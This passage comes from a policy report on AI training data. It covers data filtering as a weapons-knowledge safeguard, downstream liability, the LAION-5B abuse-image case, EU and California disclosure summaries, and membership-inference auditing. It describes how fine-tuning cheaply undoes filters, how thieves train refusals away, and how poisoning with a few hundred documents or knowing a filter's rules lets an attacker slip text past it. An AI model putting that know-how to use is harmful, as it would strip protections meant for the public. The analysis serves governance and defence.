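1. A program checked every document against a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and went straight into the training data.
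2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged relevant.

The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on the weapons-related questions, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

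The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

For ordinary products, a milder test matters more. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, as an honest company might fine-tune on its own documents. The filtered models learned no more about the dangerous topics. A competing safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is therefore the safeguard that best fits the argument for upstream rules, because the developer can do it once and customers are unlikely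 to undo it by accident.

Filtering doesn't help if the information reaches the model another way. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. A product with web search could supply such passages, although the researchers note that a person could also run the search without the model. Circuit breaking helped when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both retraining and supplied text.

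Filtering training data is also much less effective at preventing general behaviours than at removing specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Filtering would not stop a transcription model from inventing medications, because no particular set of documents teaches it to do so.

### How long the filter lasts

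Even 10,000 steps takes little computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. The researchers also trained specialised biology models without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more, and restoring their lost performance cost more, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing.

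The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise. The filter's protection therefore depends heavily on how hard the removed material is to collect. Collecting it could be a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but a minor one for a state laboratory.

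Researchers are trying to make the protection stronger. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model would have learned with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the removed documents as negative examples, following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with a billion weights, filtering alone delayed the return of medical knowledge by 0.10 million tokens of further training, while the new method delayed it by 2.09 million, about 20 times as long.

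But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty books. The figure is not comparable to the 300 million in O'Brien's test, because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and counted the tokens a model needed to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles, while O'Brien's team used exam questions on a narrower subject. A law that required a model to withstand some number of tokens would also have to specify the test.

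Filtering can also remove knowledge that customers need. Glarou and Jaggi's method damaged medical knowledge most, but it also made their models somewhat worse at biology. A company that builds software for virologists might find a filtered base model of little use, and would have to train it on the missing subject or buy another model.

Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering of training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or whether it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical example of how limited filtering can be. The developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but left filters for particular harms to future work.

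### Stolen weights and published weights

A hosted model's filters are useful only while the developer controls the weights. If thieves copy the weights, the filters stay on the developer's servers, and the thieves can train the refusals away. The copy keeps any gaps in the model's knowledge, but the thieves can afford to fill those too. A developer that relies on filters to make a dangerous model safe must therefore also protect the weights, which is why the EU's rules for systemic-risk models require security alongside testing and risk reduction.

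Security rules protect the public more than the customer. Stealing a model would not make a hospital's notes less accurate, although tampering with the model's weights could.

Publishing the weights also removes the filters, lawfully and for everyone. This is irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses, because the developer can't recall the copies. Open models aren't necessarily weak, either. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

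The developer of an open-weights model has to do most of its safety work before release, because it can do little to control a copy on someone else's computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the many versions that others might make as well as the one they publish, and to have testers with full access try to undo the safeguards. It adds that current safeguards typically fail such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available technical measures by stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

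Openness also has a safety benefit. Seth and colleagues could repair their clinical assistant in seconds because they had its weights, while a customer of a hosted model may have to ask the developer for help. Open release therefore weakens the case for relying on upstream duties alone, and makes downstream companies better able to carry out duties of their own. Regulators may also find the downstream company easier to reach when the upstream developer is abroad, as DeepSeek is for European and American regulators.

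### Who should answer for a modified model?

A customer's product can lose the base model's safeguards even if the upstream developer complied with every rule. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways to deal with this and looks at how other industries handle modified products.

| Option | What it might require | Comparison | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
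| Safety margins | The upstream developer allows for likely modifications when it judges whether a model is safe | None given | Nobody can foresee every modification |
| Limits on modification | The upstream developer caps or forbids some fine-tuning | Dose limits for food additives | Useful products may become impossible |
| Monitoring and vetting | The upstream developer checks who modifies the model, and how | Chemicals that can be made into explosives | Loss of customers' privacy |
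| Direct duties downstream | The company that modifies a model registers, tests and documents it | Medicines and aircraft | Burdens on many small companies, and costly enforcement |
| Liability and voluntary guidance | Courts award damages after harm, or governments publish advice | None given | Slow or weak incentives |

Safety margins suit some risks better than others. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of them raised test scores more than training with five times the compute would have. An upstream developer could allow for this by assuming its model is more capable than it appears in testing. Refusals leave less room for a margin because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. The clinical assistant's rate fell by 29.5 points, so it would have had to start at almost 110% to finish at 80%.

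Limits and monitoring can work for a hosted model because the developer controls the fine-tuning service. But if the law holds the developer responsible for its customers' changes, its cheapest response may be to forbid most of them, which would also increase its market power. Monitoring could involve the developer inspecting a note-taker company's recorded consultations, and a search for harmful examples would still miss the harmless data that weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi, Seth and their colleagues. Neither measure is practical for models with published weights.

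The chemicals comparison has the same limit. EU law requires sellers of certain explosive ingredients to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A company that sells access to a model can do the same, but a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has no buyers to check. Food rules carry over to AI better. Every European food business must record who supplied a product and who bought it, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient. Similar records for AI would show which products use a faulty base model.

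Direct duties could follow the rules for medicines and aircraft. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, and a company that changes a licensed drug must notify the regulator of small changes and get approval for large ones. Someone who fits new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs another certificate covering the wingtips' effect on the whole aircraft. Under similar rules, the maker of the clinical assistant would have had to repeat the base model's refusal tests and explain the fall of almost 30 points.

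Both systems, however, start from an original that a regulator has approved. Neither the EU nor California approves base models before release, so a downstream company has no official result to match. Upstream developers could partly make up for this by giving customers their safety tests and the base model's scores on them. Williams and colleagues suggest, as voluntary guidance, that upstream developers provide or recommend such tests.

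The number of companies is the main obstacle to direct duties, as it is to rules on applications. By early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models. Relying on liability instead would spare companies that do no harm, but a patient would have to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Williams and colleagues also found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, which is a reason not to begin with the heaviest rules.

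They recommend voluntary guidance for now, and a duty on upstream developers to consider likely modifications whenever the law regulates their models. They would place duties directly on downstream companies later, if harm from modified models justified it. These duties would apply only if the law already covered the original model and the downstream company either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. The company would have to register and show either that the modified model was still safe enough or that the company had added protection.

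This would spare most small companies, but whether a company is covered would depend on what it knows. The maker of the clinical assistant did not mean to weaken any safeguards and, without a test, would have no reason to suspect it had. It would fall outside the rules, and testing the product might bring it within them. The EU's compute threshold for modified models would not cover it either. Requiring companies to rerun a standard safety test after fine-tuning would catch such cases, provided the upstream developer supplied the test and small companies could afford to run it.

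## Does disclosing training data make products safer?

As the Whisper case showed, disclosure makes a product safer only if somebody acts on it. For training data, that takes four steps:

1. Someone outside the company finds the information.
2. They understand it well enough to know what the model learned from.
3. They detect a problem.
4. Someone with control over the data, the model or the product fixes it.

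The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public image dataset. Outsiders took more than a year to find a serious problem in it. Its makers could still fix the dataset by then, but nobody could recall the models already trained on it.

### How outsiders found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a public index of about 5.8 billion images on the web. The index contains links and captions, so developers download the pictures from the original sites. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with public weights, trained it on parts of the dataset.

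The problem was not obvious even though the dataset was public. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a user flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied the following March that the link was dead and the team had removed it anyway. Another researcher then noticed a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation and tipped off David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that his team started work in about September 2023.

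*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly by comparing hashes, short codes that identify files. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, so the team could look for matches without viewing any pictures. The team also searched for images similar to the known ones and had outside bodies verify these. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, the study found more than 3,000 suspected images, and the outside bodies confirmed about a third of them.

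The search depended on having the complete index. LAION eventually removed 2,236 suspect links, about one in every 2.6 million, which is far too few for a sample check like China's to find reliably. The filters LAION ran before publication also missed them.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, after checking it against about 16 million hashes. LAION (2024) explains that it could find abuse images without opening them because it had computed a hash for every image in March 2023. It had done so as a security measure, to detect whether someone had swapped the picture behind a link, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how attackers might poison such datasets.

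### The models already trained on it

Most of the concern was about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had created with funding from Stability AI. A surviving copy of the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, discloses that it was trained on a subset of LAION's data. Thiel's report recommended that platforms stop distributing models built on version 1.5 unless they had proper safeguards.

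Eight months later, version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 6 million downloads in a month, AI safety specialists reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The specialists had asked the platforms why they still hosted the model, and Runway took it down within days of those questions. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

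The model remained available after that page was removed. Civitai, another platform, kept version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it had no knowledge of the training data. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers a file identical to the original. In November 2024, a case study on the child-safety organisation Thorn (Partnership on AI, 2024) reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities.

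It is also unclear how much the abuse images in the dataset contributed to this. The Stanford team cautioned that their presence does not necessarily influence what a model produces (TechYes, 2023). The Thorn case study attributes the danger both to the abuse images and to the model's learning from sexual images of adults alongside ordinary images of children. Removing 2,236 links deals only with the abuse images. To prevent a model from combining the adult sexual images with the ordinary images of children, a developer would have to exclude one of the two, and would need to know the broad composition of the dataset as well as whether it contained anything illegal.

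It is hard to establish whether the discovery made later products safer. Stability AI said it trained its subsequent models on filtered data. But it had also said in December 2023 that it filtered LAION's data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), so some of that filtering may not have resulted from Thiel's discovery. The clearest benefit is to developers who train on the repaired dataset or use it to clean their old copies.

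Because it was open about its data, LAION had to withdraw its main product for eight months amid terrible publicity, while companies that kept their datasets secret faced no comparable search. Those companies may have had similar images in their data, since they too collected it from the web. If disclosure is voluntary, developers who disclose take risks that their competitors avoid. This is a reason to legally require every developer to disclose, provided that outsiders can search what is disclosed.

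### What an EU summary would have shown

The EU's training-data summary would help with some of this. Under its template, a developer that trained an image model on LAION-5B today would have to name and link to the dataset if it made up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content. The maker of a derived model has to name the original model and link to its summary, if there is one. After a discovery like Thiel's, anyone could then use the summaries to trace the affected models, including many that did not use the dataset directly.

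The summary would not have helped anyone make the discovery. If the developer had collected the same pictures with its own crawler, it would only have had to describe them and list the domains that supplied the most content. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the known images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. A list of those domains would not have shown which pictures the developer took from them.

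Developers can also leave smaller public datasets unnamed. A developer that used 100 million public images could describe a collection of 2 million in general terms without naming it. An attacker could fit 250 poisoned documents in a far smaller collection.

These gaps follow from the summary's purpose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts companies that build applications third, after copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. The Commission hopes these companies can judge the diversity of the data and take measures against discrimination, but the template is too coarse to help them much. For example, speech models trained on 20,000 and 900,000 hours of audio fall within the same size band, and that difference might matter a good deal to a company that makes a note-taker.

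One field does have a safety purpose. Developers must describe in general terms how they kept illegal content, such as child abuse images, out of the training data, so that the model does not reproduce it at scale. They do not have to say how much of it they found or how well their filters worked.

The confidential technical file that the AI Office can demand can cover more than the public summary, and officials, unlike Thiel, can order changes. But because the file is confidential, outside volunteers cannot use it to look for problems. In the LAION case, one researcher spotted a caption, another knew how to search for abuse images, and charities supplied the hashes. An official with the file would need a reason to look for a particular problem and the expertise to find it.

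### Grading the summaries

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have tried to measure how well developers complete the template. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer names its crawlers and whether a link leads somewhere relevant. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and a colleague verifies the result. Important items count up to 25 times as much as trivial ones. The summary receives two letter grades, one for transparency (whether the information is present and clear) and one for usefulness (whether a reader can access and understand it).

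A good grade does not mean that the data was safe or that the summary is true. According to its *Methodology*, the AI Accountability Lab assumes that an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer can also score well when it has little to disclose. The template requires very little about licensed data, and Bria AI earned a B+ and an A for an image model trained only on such data.

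In January 2026, five months after the duty began, the researchers found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of these companies had published a paragraph or so about their data instead. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the full passage for GPT-5, a single sentence about data from the internet, partners, users and human trainers.

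More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries found and 20 believed missing by 7 August 2026, days after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page counted 80 found and 46 missing. The share of models with a summary had slipped from 66% to 63%, though the comparison is rough because the lab decided in August to start counting some closely related models separately. The models listed without a summary include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a product company could easily be using one of them.

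The table shows some of the 64 summaries that the lab had graded by December.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
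| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Small developers of open models hold most of the top places, and the largest laboratories mostly score between C+ and D+. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that the work is not too burdensome, since small teams have managed it. Their argument is persuasive about the effort but less so about the difficulty, because the small teams often had simpler data to describe. For example, most of the section on scraped material did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, while Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Large companies also have more to lose in copyright suits.

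In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs, but Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have not. The lab's list of missing summaries omits both companies, so the count of 46 is probably too low if their models are on the EU market.

The faults the lab described in August affect every step from disclosure to safety. Its researchers found some summaries almost by accident, on pages far from the rest of the model's documentation. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, which makes it hard to tell what data went into each model. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. If one version turned out to contain poisoned pages, nobody outside those companies could tell which models were trained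 on them. No developer listed the individual websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires the main ones.

Answers about illegal content were no better. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images, though every developer of an image generator should expect that question since links to such images were found in the LAION-5B training dataset.

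### California's disclosures and the Transparency Index

The first disclosures under California's AB 2013 were even less specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed all twelve items in the statute but named no dataset or source. They used broad categories, such as public information, data from partners and synthetic data. The law calls for a "high-level summary" without defining the level of detail, and it allows estimates and ranges. A note-taker company that read both documents would have almost no basis for choosing between the two suppliers.

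Voluntary disclosure remains limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, from data and computing power to effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the indicators and the addition of new companies may explain part of the drop, but most of the companies scored in both years also got lower scores, with Meta falling 29 points and Mistral 37. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

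IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that corporate customers can get information that consumers cannot, although the index does not show that customers caused the difference. Developers that published their models' weights were not always open about their data. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open models, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged only 30.

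According to the index, none of the companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests they used to evaluate their models. This matters directly for safety because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A note-taker company that chooses a supplier by its model's score on a medical exam needs to know whether the exam was in the training data. Neither the EU's template nor California's list of twelve items specifically requires companies to disclose this overlap.

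### Contents and decisions

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) argues that listing what a dataset contains conceals the important choices, which are about how and why a company selected its data. Crawlers, for instance, visit pages in an order of priority, and research shows that this order can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. A reader of the list sees many such sites but cannot tell whether the developer chose them deliberately, inherited them from a default setting or considered an alternative. Orr compares the current disclosures to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and doubts that more detail of the same kind would produce accountability.

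The LAION-5B case supports only part of this. LAION had published both the index and an account of its filters. Readers of the account would have learned that LAION had tried to exclude abuse images, and might have been reassured. Only the dataset's contents showed that the filters had failed. For rare and dangerous items, then, a searchable list of a dataset's contents is more useful than an explanation of how the developer made the dataset.

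Orr's objection is stronger when the problem is unbalanced data. Suppose a note-taker misunderstands patients with a regional accent. The company could not tell from a list of audio sources whether the developer had left those speakers out, removed their recordings as low quality or never checked. The reason matters because it determines whether the developer can fix the fault easily. But the company should start by testing the model on such patients' speech. Yahia and colleagues found that training data does not reliably predict a model's biases, so a better list or explanation would not replace that test.

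Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) defend the summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They acknowledge "significant shortcomings" in the template but call it the best chance for now to learn what leading models are trained on. A common form also lets outsiders compare companies and complain about particular blanks, as in the Dublin audit, which they could not do when each company wrote whatever it liked.

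Open Future suspects that all the large developers train on much the same material, everything publicly available, and that properly completed summaries would therefore list nearly identical websites. If so, the summaries would not help a company choose between suppliers. They would still be useful to a regulator, because a poisoned site or a badly skewed archive would affect almost every model on the market, and switching suppliers would not solve the problem.

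### Could more detail help attackers?

A developer might reasonably object that detailed disclosure would also help someone who wants to corrupt its data. An attacker who knows which sites a company crawls knows where to plant poisoned text for the next model. LAION-5B was exposed in this way because it listed the address of every image and developers downloaded the images later.

Disclosing the details that EU law requires probably adds little danger. The summary describes data that the developer has already collected, and the most heavily used sources are easy to guess. If Open Future is right that the large developers all use the same public web, an attacker can simply publish there. Souly and colleagues' experiments needed only 250 documents, so the attacker does not need to find a site that supplies a large share of the data. The Commission's notice justifies the limits on detail as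 protection for trade secrets and confidential business information, not as a security measure.

Other details would be more dangerous to publish. An attacker who knew a filter's exact rules could write text that passes it, and knowing the timing of future crawls would help them decide when to plant that text. If a developer listed the documents it removed because they might help someone build a weapon, people trying to build one could use the list to find them. Full datasets also contain private information. During its clean-up, LAION removed links reported by Human Rights Watch to pictures that might reveal personal details about children.

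LAION faced a version of this problem when it published the repaired index. If it had removed only the 2,236 suspect links, anyone with the old index could have compared the two and obtained a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time to hide the suspect ones. Owners of old copies can delete all the links that LAION removed without knowing which were illegal.

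The timing of a disclosure matters too. LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the organisation responsible before they tell the public, so that it has time to remove the danger. But the user who flagged an entry in August 2022 waited seven months for an answer. A disclosure law that invites outsiders to search training data would work better if it also gave them somewhere to report what they find and set the developer a deadline for responding.

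Giving different readers different details would remove much of the conflict between disclosure and security. The public could see the names and versions of datasets and the main websites, which are enough to trace affected models. Regulators and approved researchers could examine filter rules and samples of the data under confidentiality. Even they would not need to see the data to check for known abuse images. A developer could compare its files with the hash lists of child-protection organisations before training, as LAION now recommends, and report the number of matches. This check would miss any image the organisations have not yet catalogued, including the new candidates that Thiel's team found by searching for similar pictures.

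## Can anyone check what a model was trained on?

A developer that reports no matches with the lists of known abuse images may be telling the truth, but outsiders have only its word. The same goes for the EU's training-data summaries. Someone who wants to check a developer's account of its data may face any of three claims:

- **Use:** the developer trained the model on a particular document.
- **Non-use:** the developer did not train the model on that document.
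- **Completeness:** the developer's list covers everything it trained the model on.

When a researcher finds a poisoned website, a company that builds products on a model needs to know whether the model was trained on it. If the company relies on the model's exam scores, it needs to know that the model wasn't trained on the exam questions. It also needs the developer's list of sources to be complete, because a bad source could be one the developer left out.

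It is easiest to show that a model was trained on a particular document, because one strong piece of evidence is enough. A model that recites several pages of a manuscript has almost certainly learned from a copy. Failure to recite the manuscript is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models learn from much text that they cannot repeat. Showing that a list of training data is complete is harder still, because it requires showing that the model wasn't trained on any document missing from the list, including documents the checker has never heard of.

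It is also hard to define what counts as text a model was not trained on, because so much text contains pieces of other text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) looked at Wikipedia articles that the makers of a large dataset had kept out of its training portion. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in those articles appeared in the training portion anyway. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, which is fully public. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of data and discarded 156 candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. The documents they kept may still contain shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps. This was close to the best case for a checker, because checkers normally have no access to the training data.

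### Membership inference

Without the data, a checker can still question the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given document was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. It relies on the tendency of models to do better on examples they have already seen. For a language model, one common version works like this:

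1. The checker runs the document through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. The checker averages these into a "loss", which is low when the model predicted the text well.
3. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the checker subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model.
4. If the result is below a chosen threshold, the checker flags the document as used.

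In symbols, the score of a document *x* with *n* tokens is

$$s(x) = L(x; M) - L(x; M_{ref}), \qquad L(x; M) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *M* is the model under test and *M_ref* the reference model.

Researchers usually grade such tests by their AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen document from the training data above a randomly chosen document that wasn't in it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

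Some early results on language models were misleadingly good. In one popular benchmark, the documents used in training were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the unused ones were from after 2023, so a test could succeed just by separating old articles from new ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that correctly identified 94.7% of the training articles, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, without using the model.

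When Duan and colleagues removed such clues, the tests barely worked. They tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion weights, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They attribute this to the size of the training data, training on it only about once, and the overlap between used and unused text.

A test that takes more computing does somewhat better. The checker trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights to try this. The AUC never reached 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, though it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model saw half the data twice instead of all of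 it once. But most of the experiments needed 128 reference models for each test, and no regulator could afford to train a leading commercial model 128 times.

The most recent results are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. Accuracy improved with size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect the largest models to be easier to test. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data, which gives some hope of detecting when a developer has trained on exam questions. A note-taker company can avoid using test questions the model has already seen by writing its own test consultations after the model's release.

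### One million candidates

An AUC is a poor guide to how many accusations would be correct, because that depends heavily on how rare used documents are. Suppose the developer used 1,000 of a checker's million candidate documents, and the test catches 20% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 200 used documents and 9,990 unused ones, so only about 2% of the accusations would be correct.

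| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not used | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,190 flags, only 200 are right, or about 2%. In general, if *u* is the share of candidates that the developer used, *t* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{u\,t}{u\,t + (1-u)\,f}$$

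For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.02%.

A catch rate of 20% is also generous. At the same false-alarm rate, the methods Wang and colleagues tested on models with up to 2.8 billion weights caught between 0.6% and 2.5%. At 2.5%, 25 of the checker's roughly 10,000 flags would be correct. Hayes and colleagues report a much higher share, with 713 correct among the 1,000 documents their test flagged most strongly, partly because the developer had used half of their candidates. Picking at random would have been right about 500 times.

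The test has some use for someone who can also see the developer's files. Used documents are about twenty times more common among the flagged documents than in the original million, so the flagged ones are a sensible place to start looking. But the test provides almost no evidence that a document wasn't used. If the test doesn't flag a document, the chance that the developer used it falls only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

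### Evidence that could stand up in court

The worked case assumes that the checker knows the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model. To measure it, the checker would have to retrain the same model without the document and see how it behaves, but the checker doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method.

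They illustrate the problem with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A checker compares how well a model predicts the book with each name, finds that it does much better with "Harry Potter", and concludes that the model was trained on the book. But a model trained only on Wikipedia would show the same difference, because the book's publication led people to write about Harry Potter across the web. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a related weakness in earlier tests, which often flagged documents that the developer had not used but that closely resembled ones it had. A developer could show such errors to a judge and discredit the auditor.

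Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead. A model may reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word. An author may watermark text before publishing it, by subtly favouring certain words, and later look for the same pattern in the model's output. Or a publisher may plant a "canary", a random string hidden in a web page's code. If the publisher drew the string from *N* possibilities, and the model finds it among the *k* most likely of them, then

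$$\text{false-alarm rate} \leq \frac{k}{N}$$

If a publisher picks its canary at random from 1,000 possible strings and the canary ranks in the top ten, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because it made the random choice itself. But it has to plant the canary before the developer collects the page, and the developer may delete the canary when cleaning the page's code. All three methods can support only claims that data was used.

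Testing many documents together also helps. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when it combines the faint signals from many documents. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses whole datasets to test directly for non-use. The method compares the model with a reference model that cannot have been trained on the dataset, perhaps because it predates the dataset, and ranks the documents by how well each model predicts them. Two models that were not trained on the documents should largely agree on the ranking. In one experiment, two such models had a rank correlation of 0.84 on a set of Wikipedia articles, which fell to 0.25 after one of them trained on those articles and other new text.

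To decide how much agreement is enough, the researchers train a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the model under test. If the model under test agrees more with the original reference model than with this copy, they conclude that its developer did not use the dataset. The test needs only about 100 documents, but it cannot show that an individual document was not used. Some of the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues describe also remains, because the copy only approximates how the real model would behave after training on the dataset.

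### Re-running parts of the training

A developer that wants others to believe it can keep evidence as it trains. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a "proof of training data". Their version has five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset. Changing any of the data would change the hash completely.
2. The hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer cannot tailor either to a false story.
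3. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints.
4. A verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, so the verifier tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it.
5. The verifier re-runs some of the segments between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

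The memory test detects invented checkpoints, two training runs joined together, and the omission of even a small part of the declared data. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, plus whatever the verifier needs to re-run segments. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million weights and tried the memory test on models with up to a billion.

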